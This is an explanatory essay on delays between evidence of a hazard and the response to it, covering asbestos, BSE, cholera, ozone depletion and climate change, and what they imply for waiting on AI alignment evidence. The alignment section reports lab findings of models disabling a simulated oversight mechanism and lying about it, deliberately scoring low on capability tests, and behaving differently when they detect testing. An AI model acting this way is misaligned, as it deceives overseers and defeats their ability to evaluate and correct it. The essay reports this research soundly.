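# The delay between evidence of a hazard and the response to it, from ozone depletion to AI alignment

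## What counts as a delay between evidence and response?

A response delay is the time between strong evidence of a hazard and a response that reduces it. The hazard may be a chemical, a consumer product, a disease or a technology. In the history of pollution and public health, many delays lasted decades and a few lasted only days. This history is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), where one approach to risk is to put off expensive precautions until there is clearer evidence of how hard it is to make advanced systems do what people intend. Whether this is wise depends partly on how quickly institutions act once they have the evidence.

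Measuring a delay sounds like simple subtraction. The trouble is that a hazard rarely has one moment at which people knew about it, or one at which they acted. Four dates cover most of what anyone could mean by either:

- the first credible warning, when a qualified observer reports evidence of harm;
- the first authoritative assessment that accepts the hazard, when a body whose job is to weigh evidence, such as a national academy, concludes that the harm is real;
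- the first binding measure aimed at it, such as a law or a treaty limit;
- the start of a sustained fall in exposure or emissions.

In an invented example, factories use a solvent to clean metal parts. In 1960 a works doctor reports liver disease among the people who handle it. In 1975 a national academy reviews the studies and agrees that the solvent is the cause. Parliament limits its use in 1980 but gives factories a long time to convert, and workers' exposure does not start to fall for good until 1990.

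| Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative assessment, 1975 | Binding measure, 1980 | 5 years |
| Authoritative assessment, 1975 | Sustained fall in exposure, 1990 | 15 years |
| First credible warning, 1960 | Sustained fall in exposure, 1990 | 30 years |

If regulators restrict a solvent 30 years after the first warning and 5 years after the official assessment, a minister defending the government's record would cite the 5 years, while a lawyer for the sick workers would cite the 30. Both figures would be correct, so a delay means very little without its start and end dates. Inconsistent start dates can also make similar responses look different. If the delay for one solvent is counted from the first warning and the delay for another from the official assessment, the second solvent's regulators will look quicker even if the two histories were identical.

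The length of a delay depends heavily on which dates are chosen, as the case of asbestos shows. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case histories from the European Environment Agency, opens with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who in 1898 described the sharp, glass-like particles in asbestos dust and the injuries they caused. The UK government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, 100 years later. But a table in the same volume lists asbestos as a risk with known effects and known probabilities only from 1965, and counting from then gives a delay of 33 years. The end date is also debatable, because the 1998 decision covered only one form of the mineral, and counting to any earlier binding limit on dust or on other forms would make the delay shorter.

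The start of a delay is usually harder to date than its end. Strong evidence tends to arrive between the first warning and the authoritative assessment, and its exact date depends on how much proof one requires. The European Environment Agency describes a range of standards, from the "reasonable grounds for concern" of European Commission policy to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal law. It treats the choice among them as a political decision, because a different standard changes who bears the consequences of a mistake. A workable middle course is to date the start from decisive evidence, meaning evidence that would have justified action to a reasonable, informed person at the time, without knowledge of what happened later. Excluding later knowledge is meant to guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once one knows it.

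### The parts of a delay

Several different things happen while the clock runs, and what slows one of them may have no effect on the rest.

The delay begins with recognising the hazard, which in the solvent's case took the 15 years from the doctor's report to the academy's verdict. Science needs some of that time, but for some of it nobody is investigating. *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume, gives the dates for bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"). Vets identified the disease in British cattle in 1986. The agriculture ministry's early position relied on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989, and eventually showed that they did. A favoured explanation of the outbreak was that the sheep disease scrapie had infected cattle, but experiments on whether it could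 do so did not start until 1996. Throughout, the government cited the absence of evidence as reassurance. The remedy also depends on who lacks the knowledge. Sometimes nobody has it, and only research will help. In other cases the information exists but has not reached the people who make the decisions, and better communication could fix that much faster.

The next stage is deciding, which lasted from 1975 to 1980 for the solvent. By this stage an official body has accepted the science and the obstacles are likely to be money, law and bargaining, so more research does little to shorten the delay. The European Environment Agency found that decision-makers had effectively ignored even "loud and late" warnings about asbestos, acid rain and industrial chemicals called PCBs, for short-term economic and political reasons.

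Then someone has to put the measure into effect. A ban may allow a transition period or exempt important users, and old equipment may stay in service for years. For the solvent, this stage took a decade, longer than Parliament took to legislate.

The last wait is for harm to fall, and it comes after all four dates. A regulator who acts late cannot shorten it. The European Environment Agency contrasts cholera, which strikes within hours of exposure, with asbestos, which takes decades to cause disease. In 2001 it put British deaths from asbestos at about 3,000 a year and expected 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years, all from exposure that had already happened. If the solvent's liver disease took 20 years to develop, cases might not begin to fall until about 2010, half a century after the doctor's report.

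The stages need not come in the order that the solvent suggests. In 1849 the London physician John Snow published a pamphlet arguing that contaminated water spread cholera. When about 500 people died in ten days around Golden Square in 1854, he found that nearly all of the 83 early victims he traced had drunk from one pump in Broad Street. He recommended removing the pump on 7 September, and the authorities took off its handle the next day. They did so although the Royal College of Physicians had called his theory "untenable" and the General Board of Health had also rejected it. Robert Koch announced his discovery of the cholera bacterium 30 years later. Counted from Snow's recommendation, the delay was one day; counted from his pamphlet, it was five years; and counted from the discovery of the mechanism, the response came 30 years early. (The outbreak was already declining when the handle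 came off, so its removal deserves only part of the credit.)

### The Late lessons reports

The European Environment Agency made this sort of comparison in a 2001 report on whether societies could become better at acting early enough to prevent harm. The report covered fourteen case histories, among them asbestos, benzene, BSE, collapsing fisheries and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The editors gave every author the same four questions: when the first credible scientific early warning came; what regulators and others did or failed to do about it, and when; what their actions or inaction cost, and whom they benefited; and what lessons might help future decisions.

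The first two questions give the start and end dates of the delay. The European Environment Agency judged that the delay was "certainly many years or decades" in many cases, and more than a century in some. The question about costs was the hardest to answer, partly because most authors were technical experts and partly because there is no credible way to combine such different gains and losses into one figure.

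These cases support less generalisation than the length of the list suggests. The editors chose well-known hazards whose effects science had since established, and every case was what they call a false negative, something that governments once treated as harmless and that turned out to do harm. A sample built this way can show how long delays lasted when the warning was right, but not how often warnings are right. Most of the authors had also taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on ozone, had discovered the ozone hole. The European Environment Agency acknowledges this openly and says that conclusions should rest on "the spirit of the times" and not on hindsight, but that advice is hard to follow.

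A further volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added lead in petrol, environmental tobacco smoke and climate change, along with newer concerns such as nanotechnology and mobile phones. Seven questions structured the case studies, outside experts reviewed the cases, and an opening study of false alarms partly corrected the one-sided selection. Its explanations for delay fit more than one stage: the novelty of the problems, poorly evaluated information, opposition from the corporate and scientific establishments of the day, and institutions that favour the status quo and the short term.

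The twelve lessons from the 2001 cases are mostly advice about information. Four concern the limits of knowledge. Regulators should allow for ignorance, meaning effects that nobody has yet imagined, as well as for risks they can quantify. They should also fund long-term monitoring, search for blind spots in the science, and remove barriers to learning between disciplines. Five lessons concern how to appraise a technology. Regulators should look at the conditions of real use, question the claimed benefits along with the risks, compare alternatives, draw on the knowledge of workers and local people, and take account of what different social groups value. The last three concern institutions. Regulators should stay independent of interested parties, and governments should remove institutional obstacles to learning and action and avoid "paralysis by analysis" by reducing potential harm once they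 have reasonable grounds for concern.

Most of the European Environment Agency's advice would shorten the time it takes to recognise a hazard. Less of it is about deciding what to do, though the agency's own cases include warnings that officials had heard. The agency also notes that too much precaution can lead to lost innovation and abandoned lines of research.

### Alignment and the waiting strategy

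Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is a problem because developers train modern systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of internal settings until the system's outputs score well on some measure, and that measure captures only part of what developers want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. The report grew out of a 2023 summit of governments and drew on more than 100 experts. First, the goal developers set may be a poor substitute for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Second, the system may draw the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect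 a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Everyone agrees that alignment failures occur, but it is unclear how hard they will be to prevent in much more capable systems. It would suggest that alignment is fairly easy if these failures disappeared with ordinary effort and stayed away in real use as systems improved, and that it is hard if they survived the training meant to remove them or became more common with capability. By the end of 2025, the evidence came largely from laboratories. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Others scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would bring restrictions. Bengio and colleagues caution that models may not behave the same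 way outside the laboratory, and judged the evidence insufficient to determine whether such tendencies would grow into a loss of human control.

This evidence is hard to place on a timeline for two reasons. The first is the familiar problem of choosing a start date. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the assessment, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview at its launch, that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", which would put the start in about 2025. But Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had raised the possibility of losing control of machines more than half a century before. The second, newer problem is that leading models, unlike asbestos dust, can sometimes recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently, so a reassuring result can be weak evidence.

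A waiting strategy postpones costly safety measures until there is clearer evidence of how hard alignment is. Research and testing can continue in the meantime. Some versions include a trigger commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated finding is made. With or without one, the strategy works only if the date of the clear evidence, plus the response delay, comes before serious harm becomes hard to prevent. If clear evidence arrived in 2030, the response would come in 2035 with the solvent's shortest delay and in 2060 with its longest. The European Environment Agency suspected that asbestos, benzene and PCBs were not systematically monitored because officials had taken a similar gamble, assuming that evidence of any harm would emerge unprompted and "in good time for corrective action".

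Acting at once also carries risks, and Bengio and colleagues call the resulting bind the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. Some governments, for example, tied safety requirements to the amount of computing power used to train a model. Developers then found large gains from giving models more computing power at the time of use, which may make those thresholds less effective. Waiting is risky because the best systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The assessment recommends no particular policy, and the dilemma alone cannot settle which error is worse. That depends partly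 on how long a response takes, and older hazards provide some evidence about this.

This raises several questions. How long, between stated dates, did governments take to respond to ozone depletion, climate change, tobacco, leaded petrol and COVID-19 in its first months? How much of each delay remains if we judge the evidence only as people could have seen it at the time, and was the response slow relative to how fast the hazard grew? Did governments act because of disasters or because evidence accumulated? Did treaties and legal powers already in force shorten any of these delays? How quickly have companies and governments acted on evidence about AI so far? How much can we learn from past hazards about a technology of this kind, and when is it reasonable to wait for evidence about alignment?

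## How long did it take to act on ozone depletion?

In June 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, and in September 1987 governments signed a treaty to limit them, a response delay of 13 years. Manufacturers put these industrial chemicals into spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. The ozone layer lies in the stratosphere, above the weather, where ozone (a molecule of three oxygen atoms) absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. When the layer thins, more of that radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

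The ozone treaty took 13 years, which was quick compared with the response to asbestos, and people often cite it as proof that governments can act in time. Progress was uneven, though. The United States banned most CFC sprays within four years, but the evidence then seemed to weaken for several years before it became alarming.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

A CFC molecule contains carbon, chlorine and fluorine, bound so firmly that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks it up. This stability appealed to industry, and it also lets CFCs survive until air currents carry them into the stratosphere. There the ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom, which destroys ozone in two steps:

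1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind.
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, and the two oxygen atoms pair up and free the chlorine.

Chlorine emerges unchanged from the reactions that destroy ozone, so the same atom can destroy more. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, the chemists who published the warning in 1974, estimated that a single chlorine atom could destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules, according to *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2012), a short history from the United Nations Environment Programme. This is why a gas that makes up a tiny fraction of the air could damage the ozone layer.

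Conditions over Antarctica make the damage far worse. In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex encloses air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine into forms that destroy ozone rapidly when sunlight returns in spring. Scientists define the ozone "hole" as the area where the ozone overhead drops below 220 Dobson units. At ground-level pressure, 100 Dobson units of pure ozone would form a layer about a millimetre thick (US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration [NOAA], 2026). The 1974 theory did not include the clouds, and nobody predicted the hole.

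### Early action in the United States

Concern about the ozone layer slightly predates concern about CFCs. In 1970 and 1971 several scientists, among them Paul Crutzen and Harold Johnston, warned that nitrogen oxides, including those from a proposed fleet of supersonic airliners, could deplete ozone. In 1972 the chemical company DuPont invited other manufacturers to discuss where fluorocarbons went after use, since the world was releasing nearly a billion pounds of them a year. Nineteen companies then formed a panel that eventually funded at least $20 million of research. These details come from *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, by Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018). They took part in the phase-out and are open about which side they were on, so their chronology is more useful than their judgments about motives.

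Molina and Rowland publicised their *Nature* paper at a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. They said that a 10 per cent loss of ozone could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States alone. They asked people to boycott CFC sprays and governments to ban them. CFC manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements to question the science, and a trade magazine reportedly suggested that the two men were Soviet agents.

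Official acceptance came quickly. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences and the Department of Transportation published a study of supersonic aircraft, which also found that chlorine from CFCs would deplete ozone six times more efficiently than the aircraft's nitrogen oxides. In 1976 the Academy published a report on CFCs themselves. The 1976 report is the better choice for the first authoritative assessment because it focused on CFCs, but the earlier date is also defensible.

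By then the market for sprays was changing. There were boycotts and bans in Oregon and the cities of Berkeley and Ann Arbor, and the consumer goods company SC Johnson broke with its industry by selling sprays without CFCs and advertising them as such. Andersen and colleagues report that almost every American company had switched before 1978, when three federal agencies banned non-essential CFC uses in food, drugs and cosmetics. Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden also passed bans.

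The American ban came four years after the 1974 warning and two years after the Academy's 1976 report. Governments acted on a theory, before anyone had shown that the ozone layer was thinning. The replacement propellants were also so much cheaper that Mexico's aerosol industry led its own conversion. The ban did not cover refrigerators, foams and industrial solvents, for which substitutes were harder to find.

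### Falling estimates, 1979 to 1984

The scientific case then weakened for a time as forecasts of ozone loss fell. In 1979 the Academy estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the world's ozone. Its 1982 report cut this to between 5 and 9 per cent, and its 1984 report to between 2 and 4 per cent. The forecasts changed as chemists remeasured the speeds of the reactions involved.

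Forecasts of ozone loss left out the reactions on polar clouds, so the predicted loss was shrinking in the same years that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply. Better measurements of the reactions in the model could not reveal the missing ones. A minister who read the 1984 figures could not have known about the omission, and could reasonably have concluded that the problem was smaller than it had looked and that there was time for more research.

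Meanwhile, industry saw little reason to give up CFCs. European producers kept expanding, and most of Europe still used CFCs in sprays. The British manufacturer ICI was slow to accept the science even after the treaty. According to Andersen and colleagues, European aerosol companies denied that alternatives existed, even though the European sprays sold in the United States contained no CFCs. UNEP concludes that the bans of the late 1970s could not stop world use from growing.

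### The missed readings over Antarctica

In the Antarctic spring of 1981, instruments at Japanese, British and other research stations recorded ozone about 20 per cent below its usual level. Nobody published the readings, and according to Andersen and colleagues, researchers at different stations didn't ask one another whether they had seen the same drop. Comparing readings would have been a quick way to check whether one station's low season was due to a faulty instrument or odd weather. In 1982 the stations recorded low values again, and so did the American satellite Nimbus 7.

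NASA's software for processing the satellite data flagged ozone readings far below the expected range as probable errors, and the scientists set them aside for checking. The software reflected the general expectation at the time of a slow loss of a few per cent. NASA kept the measurements, contrary to a later popular story that a computer threw them away, and used them to confirm the ozone hole once others had reported it.

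The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi published the first report of the seasonal ozone loss in 1984, but it had almost no effect. According to Andersen and colleagues, the Japanese researchers did not appreciate what they had found and did not take it to policymakers. The scientists most involved in ozone policy were not following reports from Antarctica because they had no reason to expect trouble there.

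Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published a paper in May 1985 showing heavy ozone losses every spring since at least 1981. Farman called news conferences and blamed CFCs. Andersen and colleagues judge that he was more confident than his evidence justified. NASA maps then showed the public the ozone hole.

About four years passed between the first low readings and Farman's paper. Some of that time was justified, since a single season proves little. By the end of 1982, though, anyone could have combined the satellite record with low readings from two springs at several stations. The delay after that point arose because people held pieces of the same result without knowing it, and ending it required no new science or political bargain.

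### The treaty and the phase-out

Governments had agreed on the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before Farman's paper. It was a framework treaty, which sets up institutions and procedures and leaves binding limits to later agreements. Its members promised to cooperate on research and adopt suitable policies. The text mentioned CFCs only once, in an annex, as one of many substances that might alter the ozone layer.

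Negotiations on binding limits followed, and in 1986 the industry changed its position. CFC producers and users had insisted that nobody should consider controls until science had proved the link between CFCs and ozone loss. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and the industry group Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy now said they would support global limits, although the link had still not been proved. UNEP regards these announcements as critical to the treaty. It is harder to say how far the ozone hole itself brought about the treaty, a question covered later in the comparison of disasters and accumulating evidence.

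On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs and froze the use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. It took effect on 1 January 1989, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline*.

In March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, the Ozone Trends Panel, a large group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone was also declining over the northern mid-latitudes and that the evidence pointed to CFCs as the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Later that month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The panel's conclusion about the hole has held up. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) describes man-made ozone-depleting substances as the hole's primary cause.

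The treaty's members then tightened it. In London in 1990, they agreed that developed countries would end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland's warning, 1974 | US aerosol ban, 1978 | 4 years |
| Molina and Rowland's warning, 1974 | Montreal Protocol signed, 1987 | 13 years |
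| US Academy report, 1976 | Montreal Protocol signed, 1987 | 11 years |
| US Academy report, 1976 | Lasting fall in world CFC emissions, late 1980s | about 12 years |
| Farman's paper, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol signed, September 1987 | 2 years 4 months |
| Molina and Rowland's warning, 1974 | CFC phase-out in developing countries, 2010 | 36 years |

The length of the delay depends on when the evidence is judged to have become decisive. The Academy had accepted the hazard by 1976, but its later forecasts gave honest sceptics some grounds for doubt. Farman showed in 1985 that ozone was disappearing, but did not establish why. If proof of the cause is the standard, the evidence became decisive in 1988, after the treaty had been agreed. It seems that the evidence justified cheap measures such as the aerosol bans from 1976, and that the case for expensive ones became very strong only in 1985.

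The end date is debatable too. UNEP acknowledges that the 1987 cuts were too small to protect the ozone layer. Without the later amendments, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising. If the response means limits strong enough to work, 1990 or 1992 is a better end date than 1987, and the delay from the Academy's report is 14 or 16 years.

### Why the response was not slower

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. When a company with a quarter of the world market accepts limits, the others have a much weaker case that limits are impossible. Nearly all the countries that made CFCs or used them heavily signed the treaty in 1987, so it covered most CFC production and use from the start.

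Substitutes were also affordable, though in 1987 this was an estimate. The US Environmental Protection Agency assembled a team of experts from five countries, who calculated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs. CFCs were a cheap ingredient, selling for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, so the replacements would cost roughly $4 to $9. The team also found that containing and recycling the refrigerants and solvents already in use would cost less than the new chemicals and could start sooner.

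Even this was too pessimistic. By 2017 only about 15 per cent of the former uses had moved to the fluorinated replacements. For the other 85 per cent, according to Andersen and colleagues, industry had found different technologies, contained the chemicals better or done without them. Negotiators were also too pessimistic about halons. In 1987 they thought halons so essential to fire safety that they would agree only to a freeze. Five years later they agreed that developed countries would phase them out completely by 1994.

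But cheap substitutes cannot be the whole explanation, because Europe had them too. European companies could make sprays without CFCs for American customers but chose not to do so at home. Public pressure, and then the law, set the United States apart. The boycotts mattered most at the beginning, when they gave companies a commercial reason to switch before any regulator required it. They could do less about solvents and industrial refrigeration, where the buyer was usually another company.

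The order of events also limits how much the treaty's trade rules and fund can explain. Members agreed to restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so that a country that wanted to keep using CFCs would have to join and accept limits. According to UNEP, nobody ever had to enforce these sanctions. Developing countries received extra time, and from 1990 the Multilateral Fund paid the extra cost of converting for those using less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person. By 2012 the fund had supported more than 6,000 projects and activities worth over $2.5 billion.

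The fund did not exist in 1987, so it cannot have hastened the signing that year. Together with the trade rules, it probably explains why every country joined the treaty and why CFC factories did not move to places without limits. It also helped that many of the developing-country factories that used these chemicals belonged to multinationals based in member states or made goods for export to those states.

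A single ozone treaty cannot show how much each of these advantages contributed, because they were all present together. A hazard with thousands of producers or no cheap replacement would lack several of them.

### The ozone layer in 2026

Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000, about 26 years after the first warning. By 2025 they had fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to NOAA scientist Stephen Montzka in IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). The decline is slow because CFCs last for decades in the air and still leak from old insulation and landfills.

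The hole's size varies a good deal from year to year around this trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Its area averaged 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, more than twice the area of the United States, and peaked on 18 September at 27.1 million, about 90 per cent of the record set in 2000.

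NOAA attributes the hole's size to the weather. The waves of air that normally rise from the lower atmosphere and disturb the polar vortex were weak in August and September, which left a larger area cold enough for ozone loss. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been 3 to 5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat noted that the hole was also shallower than the worst holes of the past.

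A single year is poor evidence for or against recovery. Suzanne Paulson, an atmospheric scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned against reading too much into the small hole of 2025. She said in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (Kovac, 2026) that recovery had been slower than scientists predicted and that recent years had brought no major improvement.

The standard forecast of ozone recovery comes from the scientific assessment that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP sponsor every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 edition projected that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Antarctic ozone would then recover about 92 years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

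The 55-page executive summary of the next edition, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is out, and NOAA lists the end of 2026 as the release date for the full report. The assessment updates the trends in ozone and ozone-depleting chemicals and examines proposals to cool the planet by adding reflective particles to the stratosphere.

The recovery dates in news coverage have shifted slightly. In November 2025, NASA and NOAA expected the Antarctic hole to recover around the late 2060s. A year later, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gave the date as "by the 2070s". That phrase could include the late 2060s, so the difference may just be wording.

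A more specific concern is that the Montreal Protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstock, the raw material for other products. Negotiators believed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape and that production would decline. Instead, feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent escapes, according to a *Nature Communications* study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The study estimates that this could delay recovery over the mid-latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11), to about 2073. That implies recovery in about 2066 without the delay, far later than the 2040 in the 2022 assessment, so the two probably measure recovery differently, and the length of the delay is more informative than the date.

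## How long did it take to act on climate change?

In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that rising levels of carbon dioxide (CO₂) would warm the planet appreciably. In 1997, 18 years later, governments agreed on the first treaty with binding limits on emissions, and it took effect in 2005. Global CO₂ emissions have not yet begun a sustained fall, so by that measure the response delay had reached 47 years in 2026.

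The Montreal Protocol came 11 years after the Academy's report on CFCs, so the climate treaty was slower, but not by a huge margin. The larger difference came after the treaties. World CFC emissions began a lasting decline at about the time of the Montreal Protocol, while fossil-fuel emissions of CO₂ are now more than 50% higher than in 1997.

### Climate sensitivity and the Charney report

CO₂ lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat the ground radiates, so adding CO₂ warms the lower atmosphere. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which absorbs heat even more strongly and amplifies the warming. Melting snow and ice amplify it further by exposing darker surfaces. Clouds can warm or cool the climate and are among the hardest parts of it to model.

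Climate sensitivity sums up all these effects in one number. It is the eventual rise in the average surface temperature if CO₂ doubles and the climate has time to settle. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming, so the eventual warming from any rise in CO₂ is approximately

ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀)

where S is the climate sensitivity, C is the concentration of CO₂ and C₀ is the pre-industrial concentration. An international research group that publishes a yearly account of emissions put the 2026 concentration at 427.7 parts per million, 54 per cent above the pre-industrial level, in the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). If S is 3°C, that much CO₂ would eventually cause about 1.9°C of warming. If S is 1.5°C the figure is 0.9°C, and if S is 4.5°C it is 2.8°C. (Other greenhouse gases add to this, and reflective particles from pollution offset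 part of it.)

In 1979 the White House science office asked the Academy how far it could rely on such forecasts. Nine scientists met for five days that July in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, under Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their report, the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), is usually called the Charney report.

The group relied mainly on five sets of results from existing three-dimensional simulations of the atmosphere rather than building its own model. Three came from Syukuro Manabe's team at a NOAA laboratory and two from James Hansen's at NASA. Only one of the five had been published. For a doubling of CO₂, Manabe's simulations gave about 2 to 3°C of warming and Hansen's gave 3.5 and 3.9°C.

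Charney's group then judged that Manabe's models understated how much water vapour, clouds, snow and ice would amplify the warming, and that Hansen's overstated it. So it took 2°C from Manabe's results as a lower bound and 3.5°C from the more realistic of Hansen's as an upper bound. It subtracted half a degree from the lower bound and added a full degree to the upper bound because high clouds were so uncertain. This gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a most probable value near 3°C. The group described its bounds as "at best informed guesses".

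The group was more confident that the warming would not be trivial. None of the models predicted negligible warming, simpler calculations agreed with them, and the scientists had searched for a neglected effect that might cancel the warming and found none. All of this evidence came from physics and simulation. The National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science* points out that temperature records going back to the 1880s did not yet show a definite trend.

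The report also warned against relying on such records. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study, wrote in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." The models treated the ocean as a thin surface layer or gave it no capacity to store heat, but Charney's group thought deeper water could absorb heat for decades and hide much of the warming. By the time people could detect a change, the air might already hold enough CO₂ to make a substantial change inevitable.

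The 1979 estimate has held up well. In 2021, the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, again gave a best estimate of 3°C. Its likely range, which it gave at least a two-in-three chance of containing the true value, was 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as the 1979 range. The agreement may be partly luck, given how Charney's group set its bounds, and the newer range draws on much better evidence, including observed warming and the climates of the distant past. Still, a government that decided in 1979 to wait for a more precise number would have waited four decades for one that was nearly the same.

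### From the first assessment to the treaties

Four years after the Charney report, the National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983) reprinted parts of it and broadly accepted its science, but advised against moving away from fossil fuels yet and favored more research and monitoring. The committee thought there was time to learn more and that people could adapt to a good deal of warming. These were judgments about economics and how quickly societies can change, so a better climate model could not have settled them.

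International interest grew from 1985, when scientists met in Villach, Austria, at a conference sponsored by UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization and an international council of scientific unions. They concluded that other greenhouse gases were adding substantially to the effect of CO₂, so serious warming would come sooner, and urged governments to start considering policy. In June 1988, during a hot American summer, Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99 per cent sure the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. That December the UN General Assembly called for a global response. In its first assessment, published in 1990, the IPCC was certain that human emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, but said that natural variation could still account for much of the warming to date.

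More than 150 countries signed the UN climate convention in 1992. Like the Vienna Convention on ozone, it was a framework treaty. It set developed countries a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States, which had resisted binding targets, was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits, which would have cut developed countries' emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels on average by 2008–2012. It set none for China, India or other developing countries. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against joining any treaty of that kind, and the United States never ratified it. Kyoto took effect only in 2005, after Russia ratified it.

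Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, which let each choose its own target. Members must submit their targets but are not obliged to meet them. Together they aim to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The United States has since withdrawn.

### When did emissions start to fall?

The earliest national falls in emissions had little to do with climate change. France's emissions dropped by more than a quarter in the decade after 1979 because it was building nuclear power stations to reduce its dependence on imported oil. Britain's peaked in the early 1970s and declined with its heavy industry, then fell again in the 1990s as gas replaced coal in power stations. Germany's fell after reunification, partly because much of East German industry collapsed. A fall in emissions is therefore not enough to mark the end of the delay, since by that measure France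 responded to the 1979 Charney report almost as soon as it appeared.

Policy is a more likely cause of some of the later falls in emissions. UNEP's summary of its latest Emissions Gap Report, reprinted by the blog Desdemona Despair in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), says there is evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement. Corinne Le Quéré, who led an analysis that accompanied the Global Carbon Project's figures, said that countries on every continent were cutting emissions while their economies grew.

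Emissions per person are more encouraging than the world total. The average person accounted for about 4.5 tonnes of fossil CO₂ in 1979 and just under 5 tonnes in the early 2010s. The figure has since fallen to about 4.6 tonnes. But the world's population has nearly doubled since 1979, and the effect on the atmosphere depends on total emissions.

The Global Carbon Project finds that CO₂ emissions from fossil fuels and land use together grew by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before. This slowdown came about 36 years after the Charney report and could be called the first global sign of a response, although falling emissions from land use contributed to it and total annual emissions are still rising.

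| Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | First national carbon tax (Finland), 1990 | 11 years |
| Charney report, 1979 | UN climate convention signed, 1992 | 13 years |
| Charney report, 1979 | Kyoto Protocol agreed, 1997 | 18 years |
| Charney report, 1979 | Kyoto Protocol takes effect, 2005 | 26 years |
| First IPCC assessment, 1990 | Kyoto Protocol takes effect, 2005 | 15 years |
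| Charney report, 1979 | World emissions per person begin to fall, early 2010s | over 30 years |
| Charney report, 1979 | Sustained fall in world emissions | at least 47 years |

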